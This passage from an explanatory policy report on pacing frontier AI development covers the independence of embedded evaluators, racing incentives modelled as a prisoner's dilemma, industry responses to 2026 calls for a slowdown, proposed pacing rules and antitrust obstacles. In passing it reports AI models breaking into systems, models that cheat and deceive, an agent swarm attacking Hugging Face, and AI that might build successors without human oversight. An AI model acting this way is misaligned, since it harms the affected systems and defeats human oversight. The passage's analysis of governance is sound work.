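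Anthropic accepts the principle, writing that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part, since it took no payment for its research on Anthropic's pace and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. The independence of Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another embedded evaluator in September, is less clear. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so an unfavourable report could hurt its sales.

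METR also depends on Anthropic for access, since its influence comes largely from seeing what other outsiders can't. Long contact can also make an evaluator more lenient, even without any threat. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they oversaw and were afraid to speak up, despite having legal powers and government salaries. Rotating evaluators between developers would help, though few people have the skills, and many of them already know one another. METR, for example, began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded. If he or Barnes joined the new standards body, they might have to help decide whether METR is a qualified auditor.

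METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly, saying that its evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring was weaker than it looked and that a published assessment left out most of the key evidence. This is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured METR, but METR agreed that the risk was low in all three of its 2026 reviews of these risk reports. It hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic that a valuable model was too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

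Those mild conclusions could also give false reassurance. A customer or legislator may remember only that an independent evaluator called the risk low, and forget that the judgement applied to July's models and depended on what those models couldn't yet do. Evaluators could give each conclusion an expiry date, or name the capability that would make them withdraw it. They could also list what they weren't allowed to see, as METR did in November.

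Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests a design in which developers would pay a levy into a common fund and a public body would choose the evaluators. An evaluator could then displease a developer without losing its income, as long as the law also guaranteed its access.

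## Restraint between competing developers

An evaluator with guaranteed access could tell the public whether a developer was keeping a promise to slow down. But the developer's leaders would first have to make that promise, and they may refuse if they expect a rival to race ahead.

### Why cautious leaders race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to develop their next model slowly or fast, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one company. The numbers are invented, and its rival faces the same ones.

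| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goes slow | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 1 |

If the rival goes slow, the company gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If the rival goes fast, the company gets 1 by going fast and nothing by going slow. Going fast is better either way, and the rival reaches the same conclusion. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to AI developers.

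Some leaders may care too much about safety to want to exploit a slow rival. Suppose such a leader values racing against a slow rival at 2.5, both slowing at 3, both racing at 1, and slowing alone at 0. This leader prefers to slow if the rival slows and to race if the rival races. If the chance that the rival slows is p, slowing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so the leader will slow only if p is at least two-thirds. Two cautious leaders can therefore end up racing if each thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to slow.

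A penalty can change this. With the original numbers, suppose both companies have agreed to go slow, and a company that breaks the agreement is caught with probability q and then incurs a penalty s. Racing against a slow rival is worth 4 − qs on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. A company with a slow rival therefore does at least as well by going slow when qs is at least 1. With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must be at least 0.5. If it were only 0.3, racing would be worth 3.4, and each company would be tempted to cheat.

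Evaluators embedded in a company could make cheating more likely to be detected, but someone else has to impose the penalty. A government could fine the company, or customers and staff could leave it. If the agreement lapses once one company cheats, the others face no penalty for racing in response, so a company that expects a rival to cheat will still race.

### Promises to assist or match a rival

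OpenAI made the most radical promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A leading developer that expects help from a rival has less reason to rush, and the rival that stops competing still has a part in the result.

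There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. Its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but they were trying to resolve a leadership crisis. The April 2026 principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, omit the promise, so it is at most an old commitment that he no longer repeats. Even in 2018, it depended on OpenAI's own judgement of whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. It also works best if one project is clearly ahead, because when several developers are close together, helping one would leave the others racing.

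Conditional pledges are less demanding, since a company promises to slow down only as long as its rivals do. They can work if companies face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the others did. In the example, a company that breaks a mutual slowdown gains 1 immediately, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival then refuses to cooperate again, the company that cheated loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another.

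The threat of losing future cooperation may not restrain developers whose leaders believe that the next round of competition will be the last. A company whose models could take over AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close, and it would then have little reason to fear losing its rivals' cooperation.

The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safety frameworks also do little to encourage restraint, because they protect a company from being the only careful one without giving its rivals a reason to be careful.

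### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic hopes to make restraint commercially worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and may copy its practices to attract the same staff and customers.

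Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check his claim. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the effect but worries that candidates might mention a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

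Embedded evaluators are the clearest public case of one developer's practice spreading to another. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Two months later OpenAI had agreements with four organisations. But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace development, and both companies had recently disclosed break-ins by their own models, so OpenAI might have moved in this direction anyway.

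Safety frameworks also spread after Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025. However, the British government had asked developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and at Seoul in May 2024 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Imitation may explain OpenAI's quick response, but government pressure is at least as good an explanation for Meta's and xAI's frameworks. The retreat of four companies from their pledges to pause suggests that weaker commitments can spread too.

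Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the benefits don't justify this acceleration. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead others to raise their standards. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence.

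Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much safer it has made them, so its record can't settle the argument, although Amodei thinks it validates the strategy.

### The 2026 campaign for pacing

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to pause, but did not stop its own work.

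Staff across the industry made a similar request on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the 1,200 in press reports. The signatories include Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

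The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down themselves or ask any company to do so immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

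Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he did not want them to stop training. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a determined swarm of agents might do.

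He had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he couldn't see what developers would do with the extra time when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models cheat and deceive, and researchers can study them. He thinks even another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend the time on alignment.

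His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November Amodei proposed that American legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their successors, each generation perhaps faster than the last. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered stopping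 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How the other developers responded

The September essay divided the industry. The table is based mainly on Huamani's Associated Press report, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

| Company | Response | What it offered to do itself | What it wanted from others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed that developers must pace the frontier | Accept embedded evaluators | National safety requirements and cooperation between developers, with or without government support |
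| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction "correct" but said the details needed work | No new commitment reported | A standards body, probably with industry funding |
| Meta | Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown | Take responsibility for its own models' safety | Each company to set its own safe pace |
| xAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | No new commitment reported | Competitors to test one another's models for a week or two |

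Musk argues that rivals understand a frontier model better than officials do and have every incentive to find its faults. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate them and delay a competitor. In GovAI's 2023 survey, letting rivals' researchers examine a model before release was one of the least popular ideas.

Zuckerberg said companies already face "significant liability" and can slow their own training whenever safety requires it. But seven weeks earlier, his chief scientist had signed a statement describing intense pressure not to slow down alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies run on, took a view similar to Zuckerberg's and said those companies should "run as fast as they can".

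Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the White House Accord two weeks later. They could do so without changing their position, because the Accord calls for monitoring and audits but sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

Supporters of pacing still have to agree on what to limit. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

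### What a pacing rule might require

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, proposed four possible rules in August. The figures in the group's *How to pace the US frontier* are tentative.

| Rule | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary pause, for example by using all computing to serve customers | That nobody is training a frontier model | Companies could stockpile data and improve efficiency for later |
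| At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for openly published safety research | How the company uses its computing | It gains most of its time at lower, less dangerous levels of capability |
| No AI research using models less than nine months old | Which models do the research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| A limit on existential risk, for example 1% a month for each company | Independent assessors' forecasts | The forecasts are subjective, and companies will press for low ones |

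The second rule would leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Companies might relabel some of that work as safety research, so the group wants them to publish the results. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that also benefited its competitors.

The group thinks the fourth rule would be best if governments could run it well, because it would slow companies only when slowing reduced the danger. But under a limit of 1% a month, if three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of a disaster would reach about 40% within 17 months. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour.

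### Does slowing alone hand over the lead?

Experts told Nolan that no developer can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. This is the best argument against unilateral restraint, and it explains why so many people who want a slowdown keep working at full speed.

The competitive argument against pausing is much weaker for short delays. OpenAI lost time and money when it halted work in August and September 2026, but it stayed at the frontier. The game's payoff of zero fits a company that stops for a year while others continue. Leaders who use it to excuse skipping three weeks of safety work are exaggerating. Altman himself said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

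### China

An agreement between American companies wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up with American ones. If American companies slowed down for long enough, China might take the lead with systems that American regulators couldn't inspect.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a technique called distillation, and may steal algorithms or entire models. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and Chinese researchers would presumably rely more on their own ideas once there was less to take.

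Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while negotiating with China, and believes the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also welcomed a new hotline through which the two governments can report AI incidents. He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment work, but if the American lead is shorter than that, the plan requires either Chinese cooperation or tighter controls that do slow China down. An agreement would need a way to verify that neither country was secretly training a more powerful model.

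### Antitrust law

American competition law makes an industry agreement risky even if every company wants one. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

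The plaintiffs' main evidence, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by companies is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement, and an executive who praises an essay hasn't necessarily agreed to do anything. A pact to limit how capable models may become, like the one Altman and Brockman suggested in November, would give plaintiffs a much stronger case.

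The companies couldn't defend the pact simply by arguing that it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether AI companies need special treatment. Nearly all opposed having Congress pass an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One specialist thought the 1978 decision might prevent regulators from weighing safety against lost competition, while others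 thought existing law could allow narrow, genuine cooperation on safety.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public confidence. Politicians have shown little sympathy for a waiver or an exemption. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration suspected would protect them from competitors.

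Developers have legally safer options. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. If Congress limited the pace of development, each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Amodei's November proposals take this route, but Congress would have to act.

### A slowdown as cover for incumbents

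Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants governments to require. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that cheap generic medicines never reach the market.

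A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the current ranking. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which reassures his investors but not a company trying to catch up. Leading developers therefore have a commercial reason to support pacing, and those behind them have one to oppose it.

A slowdown may be necessary even if incumbents have a self-interested motive for supporting it, but that motive should affect which rules legislators trust. Legislators could apply the strictest limits only to the most capable models and let smaller developers catch up to a safe level. They can also look at what a company accepts for itself. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators before anyone required it to, and Amodei opposes letting compliance with a new law shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An incumbent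 that wanted only protection would have asked for that shield. However, Anthropic has not promised to slow down while its competitors keep going, which would require a much greater sacrifice.
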